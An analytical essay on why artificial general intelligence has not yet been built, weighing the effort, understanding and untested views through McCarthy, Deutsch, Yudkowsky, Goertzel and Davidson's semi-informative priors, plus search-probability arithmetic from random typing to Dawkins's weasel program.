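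McCarthy describes MYCIN, a 1974 program that identified blood infections caused by bacteria and recommended how to treat them. As long as its users respected its limits, it outperformed both students and working doctors. Its designers had given it concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, doctors, hospitals or death, so its users had to supply the common sense. Programmers could have kept adding bacteria, making MYCIN more useful each time, without bringing it any closer to having a concept of a patient. In the 1980s companies built many programs like MYCIN, called expert systems, which store specialists' knowledge as rules. According to Mitchell, they often failed in new situations because the specialists who wrote the rules relied on common sense that they didn't know they were using.

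A test can make the problem worse by rewarding the wrong thing. AI researchers had hoped to use chess the way geneticists use fruit flies, as a simple case with general lessons. McCarthy complained that competition took over, as if the geneticists had organised fruit fly races and concentrated on breeding flies that could win them. Such breeders would have a clear test and would keep every gain, so their flies would presumably get faster, but they might learn very little genetics. Mitchell makes a similar complaint about tests of reading comprehension and language understanding. Machines had outscored people on several of them by 2021, but on many of the tests a machine could score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without having the skill the test was supposed to measure.

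This shows that early success doesn't guarantee later success. Dreyfus went further. He saw no reason to think that AI was possible at all, and if it isn't, it makes no sense to speak of incremental progress towards it. The monkey analogy doesn't support that stronger conclusion, because some first steps do lead to later success. The fallacy gives no method for identifying them.

Mitchell's own history includes a first step, the perceptron, that people overestimated and then underestimated. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated this simple neural network, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only a very limited range of problems, which made them look like a dead end. Yet Mitchell calls the perceptron a rudimentary precursor of the deep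 neural networks behind all the major AI advances of the 2010s. Those networks also needed huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Defenders of the effort view will say this progress came from decades of incremental work, while critics will say the better training methods were the missing insight.

The monkey comparison is similarly incomplete. Stuart Dreyfus's point is that climbing taller trees didn't get anyone to the moon, but distant descendants of tree-climbing primates did land there. Their rockets would have been hard to build without grasping hands, which biologists often trace to life in the branches.

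The strongest evidence against this argument would be repeated transfer, where improvements on one task also improve performance on tasks nobody was working on. If narrow and general intelligence are unconnected, progress in one field should not carry over to the next. Mitchell herself says that a machine that had learned something in the human sense could use it in different contexts, and in 2021 she called this an open problem. Language models have since become the main test of whether machines can do this.

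### A program nobody can specify

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a founder of quantum computing, has no doubt that AGI is possible. The laws of physics, he argues, allow a general-purpose computer to emulate any physical object in as much detail as anyone likes, given enough time and memory, and brains are physical objects. In "Creative Blocks", an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carried in a shortened version, he nevertheless wrote that AGI research had made no progress whatever in six decades. Nobody in 2012, he said, was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. (Ben Goertzel, who works on AGI, replied that the field had mostly lacked money and computing power.)

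Deutsch thinks the difficulty starts with the specification, the statement of what a program should do. For a program that converts temperatures, the customer can list the correct output for every input, and the programmers can write anything that matches the list. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch considers a customer who wants a program that finds new explanations of dark matter, the invisible matter whose gravity astronomers detect. A customer who could list the acceptable explanations would already have thought of them, so none of them would be new. The customer has to ask instead for an algorithm that can create explanations, and the programmers don't know how to write one.

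Programmers could try to do without a specification by breeding programs, as evolution does, and keeping those that do best in Turing's imitation game. Deutsch answers that the judge needs the ability being tested, so nobody can automate the judging without first having an AGI. In a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he also considers a vast internet project in which human judges talk to a program until it becomes an AGI. This would work only if a program that keeps a judge unsure for longer is closer to being a person, and he sees no reason to expect that. McCarthy mentions that some people are easily convinced that a rather dumb program is intelligent. A breeder who relied on such judges might end up with programs that are just better at fooling them.

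Deutsch also thinks that ordinary progress in AI leads away from AGI, whereas the monkey in Stuart Dreyfus's analogy at least gains some height. Since Turing's first design for a chess program in 1948, Deutsch says, every improvement has come from confining the search more tightly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI could decide that it would rather not win, or invent another game, but engineers make a chess program good at chess by removing those possibilities. He therefore expects no progress towards AGI from giving programs more functions chosen in advance. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he said in a Cambridge talk that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

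Deutsch thinks AGI requires a breakthrough in philosophy. He follows Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses, not by deriving theories from repeated observations. Deutsch had seen thousands of dates, all beginning with 19, but he was not surprised when they changed to 20, because he knew how calendars work. He thinks programmers can't begin to guess what functions an AGI needs until somebody understands how minds produce such explanations. He adds that the missing piece may be a single idea, because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for this ability must fit into the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees.

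A commenter in the forum discussion found a gap in the genetic argument. If intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans accounts for only the fourth, which is useless without the others. A single idea might be enough for someone who had already built the software equivalent of a chimpanzee, but nobody has built one.

The forum's main dispute was about tests. One participant argued that a computer can check an explanation of dark matter by itself. A program could generate hypotheses at random, work out what each one implies and discard those that conflict with the astronomical data. This would be slow, but it needs no human judge and no list of answers, so the remaining problem would be to make it efficient. Another participant replied that efficiency is the whole problem. A breeding program has to know at each step which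 of its bad explanations are closer to a good one, and nobody knows how to tell it that. Calling creativity "just search", he said, is like calling dark matter "just physics". (Some theorists have since tried to prove that no feasible search could find a humanlike mind.)

The first participant is right that people can write a test without knowing the answer, which refutes the simplest version of Deutsch's argument. For example, programmers can check that a program has sorted a list correctly without sorting it themselves. But agreement with the data is a weak test of an explanation, because countless contrived hypotheses also fit. Several people in the discussion appealed to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical rule that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to the simpler ones that fit. No computer can run the full rule, and its defenders conceded that the versions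 computers can run need to be much faster.

Another commenter pointed out that a poor test can still be useful. His example was programs that predict whether other programs will ever stop running. Turing proved that no such predictor can be right every time, and no test can fully grade one either. But anyone can run a program for a while, and if it stops, every predictor that said it would run forever was wrong. Someone breeding predictors could use that partial information to improve them. He also noted that evolution produced human minds without having the imitation game as its goal.

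Deutsch's own account of human origins supports that last point better than the commenter did. He argues that the ability to innovate cannot have driven the evolution of the human brain, because there was almost no innovation for hundreds of thousands of years. Preserving existing skills, such as making clothes and fires, helped people to survive. To copy such a skill, a learner has to guess what the other person is trying to do, and Deutsch thinks that creative thinking began as a way of copying. If so, natural selection produced general intelligence while selecting for something else. Programmers might do the same by selecting for a measurable skill that happens to require thinking. Deutsch can fairly reply that most measurable skills don't require it, as chess turned out not to, and that nobody can pick the right one without a theory. But he would then be arguing that unplanned success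 is unlikely or slow, rather than impossible.

Deutsch has also made his view harder to refute. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test for AGI involving a future model called GPT-8. As The Decoder reported in *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch answered that nobody can test for AGI the way they test a piece of software. He said that people know other people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking mainly consists of choosing motivations. But people piece together each other's stories from what they say and do, so Deutsch's approach still relies on examining outputs, though for longer and in a more open-ended way.

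Deutsch made a claim in 2019 that could be proved wrong. He wrote that programmers will have to give up setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it, and he agrees with Turing that people will know an AGI when they see one. If people one day recognise an AGI that was built by such training, he was wrong. A good explanation that was new to science and came from a trained program would be weaker evidence against him. The forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments…* applies his ideas to language models and denies that they can originate explanatory theories, a claim that a single clear case would overturn.

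### Calculators that store sums

*Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues for understanding through a parable about a world where people add numbers by an evolved instinct and have no idea how they do it. Their pocket calculators use a giant table of sums that a team of experts typed in by hand, covering numbers from zero to one hundred. Anyone who enters two hundred plus two hundred gets an error message. Some narrow machines specialise in the numbers between twenty and thirty. The best experts think it will take at least a century to build a machine that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

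The people in this world suggest many ways to build an adding machine, but nobody sets out to learn what addition is. They propose storing more facts, or building a machine that learns sums by looking at sets of apples or by reading them on the Web. They also propose evolving the machine, waiting for a computer as powerful as the brain, scanning a brain neuron by neuron, or training neural networks to do arithmetic without anybody understanding how. Others say that arithmetic needs quantum physics, or is too hard for humans to understand.

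The experts' method quickly becomes time-consuming. The table below is based on a typist who enters one sum a second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

| Numbers covered | Sums to store | Time to type them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 10,201 | 3 hours |
| 0 to 999 | 1 million | 35 working days |
| 0 to 999,999 | 1 trillion | 139,000 programmer-years |
| 0 to 999,999,999 | 1 billion billion | 139 billion programmer-years |

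A child who learns the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying can add numbers of any length. The rule works because numbers can be split into digits. The experts' machines treat "thirty-seven" as a single label, whereas a real processor stores it as a sequence of binary digits and can work on each in turn. Someone who doesn't know that numbers can be split this way could enlarge the table forever without discovering the rule for carrying.

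Yudkowsky took a real example from AI. A burglar alarm goes off, so there was probably a burglar, but then the owner learns of a small earthquake nearby, and a burglar becomes unlikely again. Ordinary logic can't handle this, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. Researchers devised dozens of special logics to allow for exceptions, and kept patching them. Judea Pearl's work on graphical models, which are diagrams of what causes what with probabilities attached, made the patches unnecessary. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in a thousand, independently, and that either one always sets off the alarm and nothing else does. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary rises from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent, because there are two equally likely causes. Once the owner knows about the earthquake, which fully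 explains the alarm, the same arithmetic brings the chance back down to 0.1 per cent, without a special rule about earthquakes cancelling burglars.

The parable is good evidence that a missing principle can look like a shortage of facts, and that people without the principle may spend years patching, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence has such a principle. Yudkowsky chose addition, which has a short rule that every reader knows, so the other proposals look foolish from the start. Hanson would have chosen a different parable, perhaps about people trying to build an economy, in which those who waited to discover the secret of economies would look foolish.

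Some of the foolish proposals would also work. Yudkowsky conceded a year later that their counterparts in AI, simulating evolution and copying the brain, would work. The proposal to train neural networks has held up best, because companies came to build language models in roughly that way.

He ended with the stricter claim that trying ideas without understanding the problem is like shooting blindfolded at a distant target, and that "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." The steam engine is a counterexample. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of what limits such engines. Builders improved them in the meantime because they could measure how much water an engine raised for each load of coal, which gave them feedback that a blindfolded shooter lacks.

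People may even find the principle through patches. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books's review of a book by Dreyfus, Minsky suggested that researchers might need experience with working intelligent systems, built from ad hoc mechanisms if necessary, before they could design more economical ones. The special logics fit that description reasonably well. Their many exceptions gave researchers a list of cases that a better theory had to handle.

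One can tell whether a real project resembles the parable by checking how many cases each addition helps with. In a table of sums, each entry covers only one case, and every extra digit multiplies the typing by a hundred. A project like that will take more and more work while each addition helps no more than the last, and it will still fail on the first input outside its range. If each new piece of code or data instead helps with many cases that nobody entered, the builders have found something more general than a table, even if they can't say what it is.

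## The reply that the experiment was never run

Deutsch blamed the lack of progress towards AGI on a missing idea. In his 2012 reply, Ben Goertzel blamed weak computers, a shortage of money and the difficulty of fitting together the separate parts of a mind. On his account, hardly anyone had been in a position to make a serious attempt.

This reply is close to the untested view. People who hold that view usually point out that most programmers never worked on AI, that most AI researchers worked on narrow tasks, and that their computers were too weak for most of the period. All of this is at least partly true, but it excuses the failure of some methods more than others.

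### Who was trying

The reply is right to exclude programmers who wrote software such as payroll systems, since they weren't trying to build AGI, but critics don't count them either. They count AI researchers, who by Brooks's estimate have put in at least a million person-years since 1956. If 1 per cent of that work was aimed at general intelligence, it comes to 10,000 person-years, more than three times Turing's figure for the whole job. Anyone who claims that even Turing's trial never took place has to put the share below about 0.3 per cent. It is easier to argue that Turing's figure was too low or that the work was too scattered.

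Some of the first AI researchers did aim at general intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that several of them thought it might take only a couple of decades. By one account, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42 per cent thought they would take more than fifty.

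According to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly in expert systems, which had narrow purposes and made money. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Programmers looking for work therefore had good reason to build expert systems rather than attempt general intelligence.

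So there was a trial of sorts, which involved a small number of people and ran from 1956 until about 1973, when it mostly stopped. Critics can fairly ask why. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian of the field, said that AI turned from general problem-solving systems to expert programs partly because general systems were very hard to build. Danny Hillis, later a designer of supercomputers, first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it growing so fast that general intelligence seemed close. When he joined it a few years later, the methods behind the simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. These researchers had learned from failure, but only about the methods and machines of the early 1970s.

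Nilsson wanted the field to return to its original aim. In a 2005 paper on human-level AI, he argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. He proposed measuring progress by the share of paid human work that machines could do acceptably. Goertzel made a similar case in two introductions to 2007 collections of AGI papers, one written with Cassio Pennachin and the other with Pei Wang. He and his coauthors described a field that had set out to build thinking machines and then settled on narrow problems. The introduction with Pennachin opens with a remark by Minsky that nobody had tried to make a thinking machine. In 1967, however, Minsky was convinced that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

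Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, counted 45 AGI projects in a 2017 survey. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum counted 72 in 2020. Part of the increase may reflect a better search, and a count of projects gives a handful of volunteers the same weight as DeepMind. The surveys do show that people were trying to build AGI again by 2020, but they cover only the last few years and don't measure how much work went into it in the decades before.

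### Machines that were too weak

The claim about hardware is easier to check. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forecast for Open Philanthropy, estimates that the price of computation fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. GPT-3's training run, the largest at the time of the forecast, took about 3 × 10^23 operations and cost about $4.6 million. At 1956 prices, the same computation would have cost $460 quadrillion.

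He also cites an estimate by his colleague Joseph Carlsmith that a computer might need about 10^15 operations a second to match the brain. At that rate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years, and GPT-3's training used roughly a third as many. If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, nobody before 2020 had given a program as much computation as a human brain performs by adulthood.

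McCarthy would not have accepted this excuse, since he thought the computers of the late 1970s were fast enough for anyone who knew how to program them. He and Goertzel could both be right, because the computation a project needs depends on its method. Someone with a good theory of intelligence might write an efficient program at the first attempt, but someone working by trial and error has to run many programs that fail. Weak hardware is therefore a better excuse for people who hold the effort view than for those who expected to succeed by having the right idea.

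Goertzel's third reason, the difficulty of fitting the parts together, supports the effort view less. If a mind's parts work only in combination, a programmer can improve one part for years without producing general intelligence. That would explain why decades of narrow AI had not produced AGI. But thousands of programmers working separately, as in Hanson's picture of many independent tools, might also keep failing for the same reason.

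### "Already tried and failed"

Some people who work on AGI say the experiment was run. Skaba (2018), in *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine*, asks why people can't simply write the core of a mind by hand, and answers that "we have already tried and failed". He doesn't list the attempts, but he believes they failed because a human programmer cannot write and test enough candidate programs.

His own project leaves most of the programming to the machine. AGINAO controls a small humanoid robot called NAO, which is supposed to learn in preschool-like surroundings. People wrote a core program, which generates very short programs, partly at random, and connects the output of one to the input of another. Programs that prove useful stay in the network, and the core can discard the rest. A program that recognises a horizontal bar and another that recognises a vertical bar might feed a third that recognises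 the letter T.

Skaba says that people have tried, but his diagnosis partly supports the view that the experiment was never run, because if programmers failed by testing too few programs, the trial was too small. He also gives a reason why hiring more programmers would not be enough. Each candidate for the core of a general intelligence would have to spend perhaps three years learning before anyone could judge it. One robot working without a break since 1956 would have tested 23 candidates, and a thousand robots about 23,000. A blind search for a rare program would need far more.

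Others point to the failure of particular large projects, usually Lenat's Cyc. In one online discussion, a commenter compared such projects to building pyramids and said that several huge ones had failed miserably. He suspected that the missing key to AGI would fit on a T-shirt. Someone replied that if AGI requires both a deep insight and a huge project, those projects would have failed anyway without the insight. McCarthy described a similar mix in 1977, when he said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years.

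If he was right about the ingredients, a huge workforce with no new ideas would fail, and so would a brilliant theorist with no staff. Neither failure would be much evidence of what the two could do together. The workforce's failure would still count against the effort view, because on that view the workforce should have been enough.

### How much seventy years of failure should count

To quantify this, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual updates on the resources going into AI, along with the news that nobody has built AGI. He asks how likely that person should think AGI is in the coming years.

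He starts from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). After the 64 years of failure up to 2020, the chance of success is 1/66 for the following year and about 20 per cent for the period to 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance of arriving in the first ten, odds that few people would give an ambitious research project.

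Davidson therefore replaces the 50 per cent with a much smaller first-trial chance, 1/N, as if there had already been N imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. Every real failure adds a trial without adding a success, so after n failures the chance for the next trial is 1/(N + n). The formula implies an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, so someone who starts at 1/300 per year gives AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years. Someone less sure of the starting figure should give each failure more weight. Davidson also considers a version in which each failure counts double, which makes the chance 1/(N + 2n).

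Choosing N is difficult. Davidson looked at 11 major scientific and technological achievements and found a median completion time of 75 years, but he warned that a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. After allowing for this, he estimated the annual chance of success for an ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build at 1/300 conservatively and 1/50 optimistically. He thought anything below 1/3,000 would be hard to justify. He had the best data on notable mathematical conjectures, which get solved at a rate of about 1/170 a year, but he considered them least like AGI. He chose 1/300 as his central value and called all these arguments fairly weak.

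Seventy years have now passed since 1956. Someone who accepts that nobody made a real attempt in most of them might count only ten as failures:

| Chance given to the first year | Chance for next year, counting 70 failures | Chance for next year, counting 10 failures | Increase from accepting the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3,000 | 1/3,070 | 1/3,010 | 2 per cent |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 1/310 | 19 per cent |
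| 1/50 | 1/120 | 1/60 | 100 per cent |

The reply therefore matters much more to someone who began optimistic. A person who started at 1/50 and counts all seventy failures gives AGI about an 8 per cent chance in the next ten years. Counting only ten failures raises this to about 14 per cent. For a person who started at 1/300, the chance rises only from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent. Someone who expected in 1956 that AGI would take thousands of years has little reason to be surprised by seventy years without it, or to be encouraged by hearing that nobody tried. The reply also cannot raise anyone's estimate above its starting point.

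A similar calculation tests the critics' conclusion that AGI is out of reach. Davidson considers a person who initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that AGI was impossible. By 2020 the failures should have raised that to 23 per cent if the person otherwise started at 1/300, to 37 per cent at 1/50, and to 67 per cent at 1/10. The same calculation applies to the understanding view if "impossible" becomes "impossible without a theory". A person who started at 1/50 would raise the probability of that view from 20 to 38 per cent after seventy failures, or to 23 per cent if only ten of them count.

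The record is thus strong evidence against the early researchers who expected a general intelligence within a decade or two, and most of them did lower their expectations. But it is weak evidence against someone who always thought the job would take a few centuries.

### Years, researchers or computation

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since 1957 and 2019 count equally although far more people worked on AI in 2019. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial. One is a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and the other is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single system. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI needs. On the first definition, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 10,000 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

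Counting research effort instead of calendar years increases the number of past failures, even though few people worked on AI in the early decades. Davidson estimated that AI research had been growing by about 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for American research as a whole. At 11 per cent, a year contains about ten 1 per cent steps, and at 4.3 per cent it contains about four. Each year of AI research therefore counts as two and a half ordinary years of trials. The 64 years to 2020 become about 159 years of failure, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 become about 40 years of new trials. With a starting chance of 1/300, the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2036 is 8 per cent, about twice the calendar-year figure of 4.2 per cent, because the additional future trials raise the estimate more than the additional failures lower it.

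This count includes all AI research, so the complaint that most of the work was narrow could still be right. But the count does mean people can't defend the untested view merely by saying AI has been a small, slow-growing field.

The complaint about hardware fits the model better, because it concerns when to start counting. Davidson usually starts in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, but he also tried 2000, roughly when computing power comparable with the brain's first became affordable. For someone with a first-trial chance of 1/50, the later date raises the calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 12 to 19 per cent. At 1/1,000, the forecast stays at about 1.5 per cent.

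A critic could instead move the start date earlier, arguing that people have tried to automate their work since society began. If every year since 5000 BC counts as a full failure, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2 per cent for optimists and sceptics alike. Davidson thought this absurd, because technology changed so slowly in ancient times. When he weighted each year by economic growth, population or technological progress, the period before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years. The forecasts then ranged from about 1 to 7 per cent.

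His forecasts for AGI by 2036, made in 2021, varied as follows:

| Definition of a trial | Low starting chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

After weighting the different versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18 per cent) and a 20 per cent chance by 2100 (range 5 to 35 per cent). He concluded that past failure alone could not justify a figure much below 5 per cent for 2036. Anyone who went lower must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. A critic may have good reasons for that expectation, such as Deutsch's argument about specifications, but the low estimate then rests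 mainly on those reasons rather than on the decades of failure.

### What the reviewers disliked

Two of the academics who reviewed the forecast thought the draft's figure of 7.3 per cent was much too precise for such a vague question and such subjective inputs. According to *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), an ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions in the introduction, but readers of less ideal papers have to dig for them. Another reviewer called the forecast the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions.

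He objected to using a single probability. A person may give heads a 50 per cent chance because she knows the coin is fair or because she knows nothing about it, and the number doesn't show which. He would have preferred a set of probabilities, each with a degree of confidence. He also pointed out that if AGI takes three breakthroughs in a row, the odds change after each one and somebody has to recalculate them.

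A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum post that explains the model, was harsher. He called the result useless because he thought it made no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability and relate that to every later trial. He has a point about the forecasts, because they depend more on N than on anything else, and nobody has a good way to measure N. His objection is weaker against the comparison between counting seventy failures and counting ten. That comparison shows how much the reply should matter to people with different starting opinions, and it doesn't require anyone to know which opinion was right.

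### A model with no near misses

The larger problem is that the model counts every year without AGI as a failure. In the *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson says he deliberately left out the achievements of AI research because he wanted an estimate that did not depend on anyone's opinion of how close AGI was. He admits that this probably made his forecasts for the few years after the report too high, because the best AI systems of the time were not nearly as capable as AGI.

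By 2026 the omission matters in the other direction. Language models now hold conversations on almost any subject and write working programs, but the person in isolation would learn only that more years had passed without AGI. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central forecast for 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. Much of the fall comes from having eleven years left instead of sixteen. The rest comes from counting 2021 to 2025 as further years of failure, although AI systems became much more general during them.

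His definition of AGI makes this worse. It requires programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, and for no more money. A machine could do most of the intellectual work people do and still fall short of that, perhaps because it was too expensive or was bad at a few things. Every year that such a machine existed would count as another failure in the model.

Davidson tested versions in which AGI consists of several separate achievements, each with its own odds. He adjusted them so that the overall chance of AGI in the first hundred years stayed the same. With a starting chance of 1/300, the calendar-year forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent for two achievements and 6.9 per cent for a hundred. He also tried a version with ten steps that researchers must complete in order, in which the yearly chance of AGI is tiny at first and overtakes the simple model's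 only after about fifty years. This gives the untested view some support, because failure in the first few decades would be expected and should hardly count as evidence against AGI.

But even these versions use only one fact about progress, that at least one step is still missing. If researchers had completed nine of the ten steps by 2026, most people would think AGI much closer than if they had completed none, but the model would give the same forecast in both cases.

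## How the odds change when partial success can be recognised

Neither Davidson's model nor the infinite monkey theorem accounts for partial progress. A programmer who can recognise correct parts and keep them has much better odds.

### Typing blind

If a keyboard has 50 keys and a monkey hits each with equal probability, the chance that its next six keystrokes spell "banana" is 1 in 50^6, or 1 in 15,625,000,000. The chance that n separate attempts all fail is (1 − 1/50^6)^n, which is about 53 per cent for 10 billion attempts and 0.17 per cent for 100 billion. Success is therefore almost certain with enough attempts, but each extra letter multiplies the expected number of attempts by 50.

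Woodcock and Falletta (2024) calculated how far real primates could get by typing at random in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*. They assumed a 30-key keyboard and 200,000 chimpanzees, roughly today's population, each pressing one key a second, day and night, for a working life of just over 30 years. They also assumed that new chimpanzees would replace old ones until the heat death of the universe, in about 10^100 years.

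| Text | Average keystrokes needed | Chance in one chimpanzee's life | Chance before the heat death |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10^10 | 5 per cent | Practically certain |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10^33 | 1 in 10^25 | Practically certain |
| *Curious George* (about 1,800 words) | 10^15,155 | 1 in 10^15,146 | About 1 in 10^15,042 |
| Complete works of Shakespeare | 10^7,448,366 | 1 in 10^7,448,357 | About 1 in 10^7,448,253 |

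On these assumptions, the chimpanzees make about 6 × 10^112 keystrokes, enough to make any given text of up to 76 characters likely to appear. Making a 77-character text equally likely would take thirty times as many chimpanzees. So if programmers typed at random, hiring more of them would achieve almost nothing.

### Monkeys that type programs

If a monkey types randomly at a computer, so that each bit is a coin toss, the chance of it typing a given program of L bits is 2^-L. For a program of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, the chance is about 1 in 10^301.

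A monkey typing at random is more likely to produce some long outputs by typing programs than by typing the outputs directly, because a short program can have a long output. Take a million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A monkey with two keys has a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of typing them directly, or about 1 in 10^301,030. But a program that prints "01" half a million times might need only 200 bits, so the monkey's chance of typing that program would be 1 in 2^200, or about 1 in 10^60, which is much better but still hopeless. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin worked out the general rule, which Zenil and Soler-Toscano (2013) illustrate in an interactive demonstration called *Infinite Monkey Theorem*. A random program produces a given output with a probability of roughly 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Regular outputs have short programs,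 so random programs produce them much sooner than random typing would.

*Hamlet* benefits less, because English is only moderately regular. If a program can compress the play to about two bits a letter, its 130,000 letters take 260,000 bits. The chance of producing those bits at random is about 1 in 10^78,000, compared with 1 in 10^184,000 for typing the play at random on a typewriter with 26 keys.

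For AGI, the rule favours Turing's child machine over Hanson's mass of details, since a small learning program is more likely to arise than a large collection of unrelated tools. But the program would have to be very short. A computer that tries a billion programs a second would need 18 minutes to try every 40-bit program, 37 years to try every 60-bit program, and 40 trillion years to try every 100-bit program.

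### The weasel

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a computer program whose target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 possible phrases of that length, or about 1.2 × 10^40. The program began with a random phrase and made many copies of it, with occasional random errors. It kept the copy that most resembled the target, then repeated the process with that copy. In the run he printed, the tenth generation was still gibberish, the thirtieth read METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, and the forty-third was correct. If each generation had 100 copies, the program would have tried 4,300 phrases.

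The saving is so large because a test of partial success means the tries needed for each character are added instead of multiplied. A monkey that has to get all 28 characters right at once needs an average of 27²⁸ tries. If somebody tells it after each keystroke whether that character is right, it needs an average of 27 tries per character, or 756 in total. Dawkins's program used less feedback, since it compared whole phrases, and it could lose a correct letter through a copying error, but it still needed only tens of generations.

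### The largest step decides

The same arithmetic applies to a 1,000-bit program, if exactly one program will do and a test can confirm each finished part:

| How the programmer finds it | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 bits at once | 10^301 |
| 10 tested steps of 100 bits | 10^31 |
| 90 tested steps of 10 bits and one of 100 bits | 10^30 |
| 100 tested steps of 10 bits | 100,000 |

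Splitting nine of the ten large steps into small ones cuts the work only to a tenth, because the remaining large step still takes about 10^30 tries. Nearly all the work goes into the largest steps, so the average step size is a poor guide to how long a project will take.

This makes the dispute between the effort view and the understanding view more exact. The effort view requires a route to AGI on which every step is small enough to find by trial and error and can be recognised by a test once found. According to the understanding view, at least one step is too large to find this way. An insight would then help by splitting that step into smaller ones or showing the programmer where to look.

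If all the steps are small, even a very long program is within reach. Turing's billion bits would take 100 million steps of 10 bits, or about 100 billion tries. At a thousandth of a second per test, one computer could finish in just over three years. If each test instead requires a robot to learn for three years, as Skaba thought a candidate mind would need, the search would take 300 billion robot-years, so tests have to be quick as well as informative.

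Real programs differ from the example in two ways. Many different programs may do the same job, which shortens the search. But the parts of a program also depend on one another, which lengthens the search because a later step may break an earlier one, or a part may be impossible to test until the rest exists.

Solomonoff measured the size of a step by its "conceptual jump size", the time a solution takes to run divided by the probability that the search assigns to it in advance. *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning* (Özkural, 2011) used this measure in a small experiment, in which a system searched for programs to do six simple tasks, including squaring a number, adding two numbers and raising a number to the fourth power. The six tasks took 7,150 seconds when the system started afresh on each one, but 245 seconds, about 29 times faster, when it kept its earlier solutions and made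 them more likely to come up again. To raise a number to the fourth power, the system used its squaring program twice, squaring the number and then squaring the result. Reusing the program cut the jump size by a factor of about 2,100, equivalent to knowing 11 bits of the solution in advance.

Özkural chose the tasks and put squaring before the fourth power. Someone who doesn't know how to build an AGI can't arrange the tasks so that the earlier ones help with the later ones.

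### A test without a target

The usual objection to the weasel program is that Dawkins had typed in the target phrase beforehand, so the search could only reproduce it. He admitted that this made the example misleading about evolution, which has no distant goal and favours whatever survives and breeds at the time. Nobody has the text of an AGI program to compare other programs with, either.

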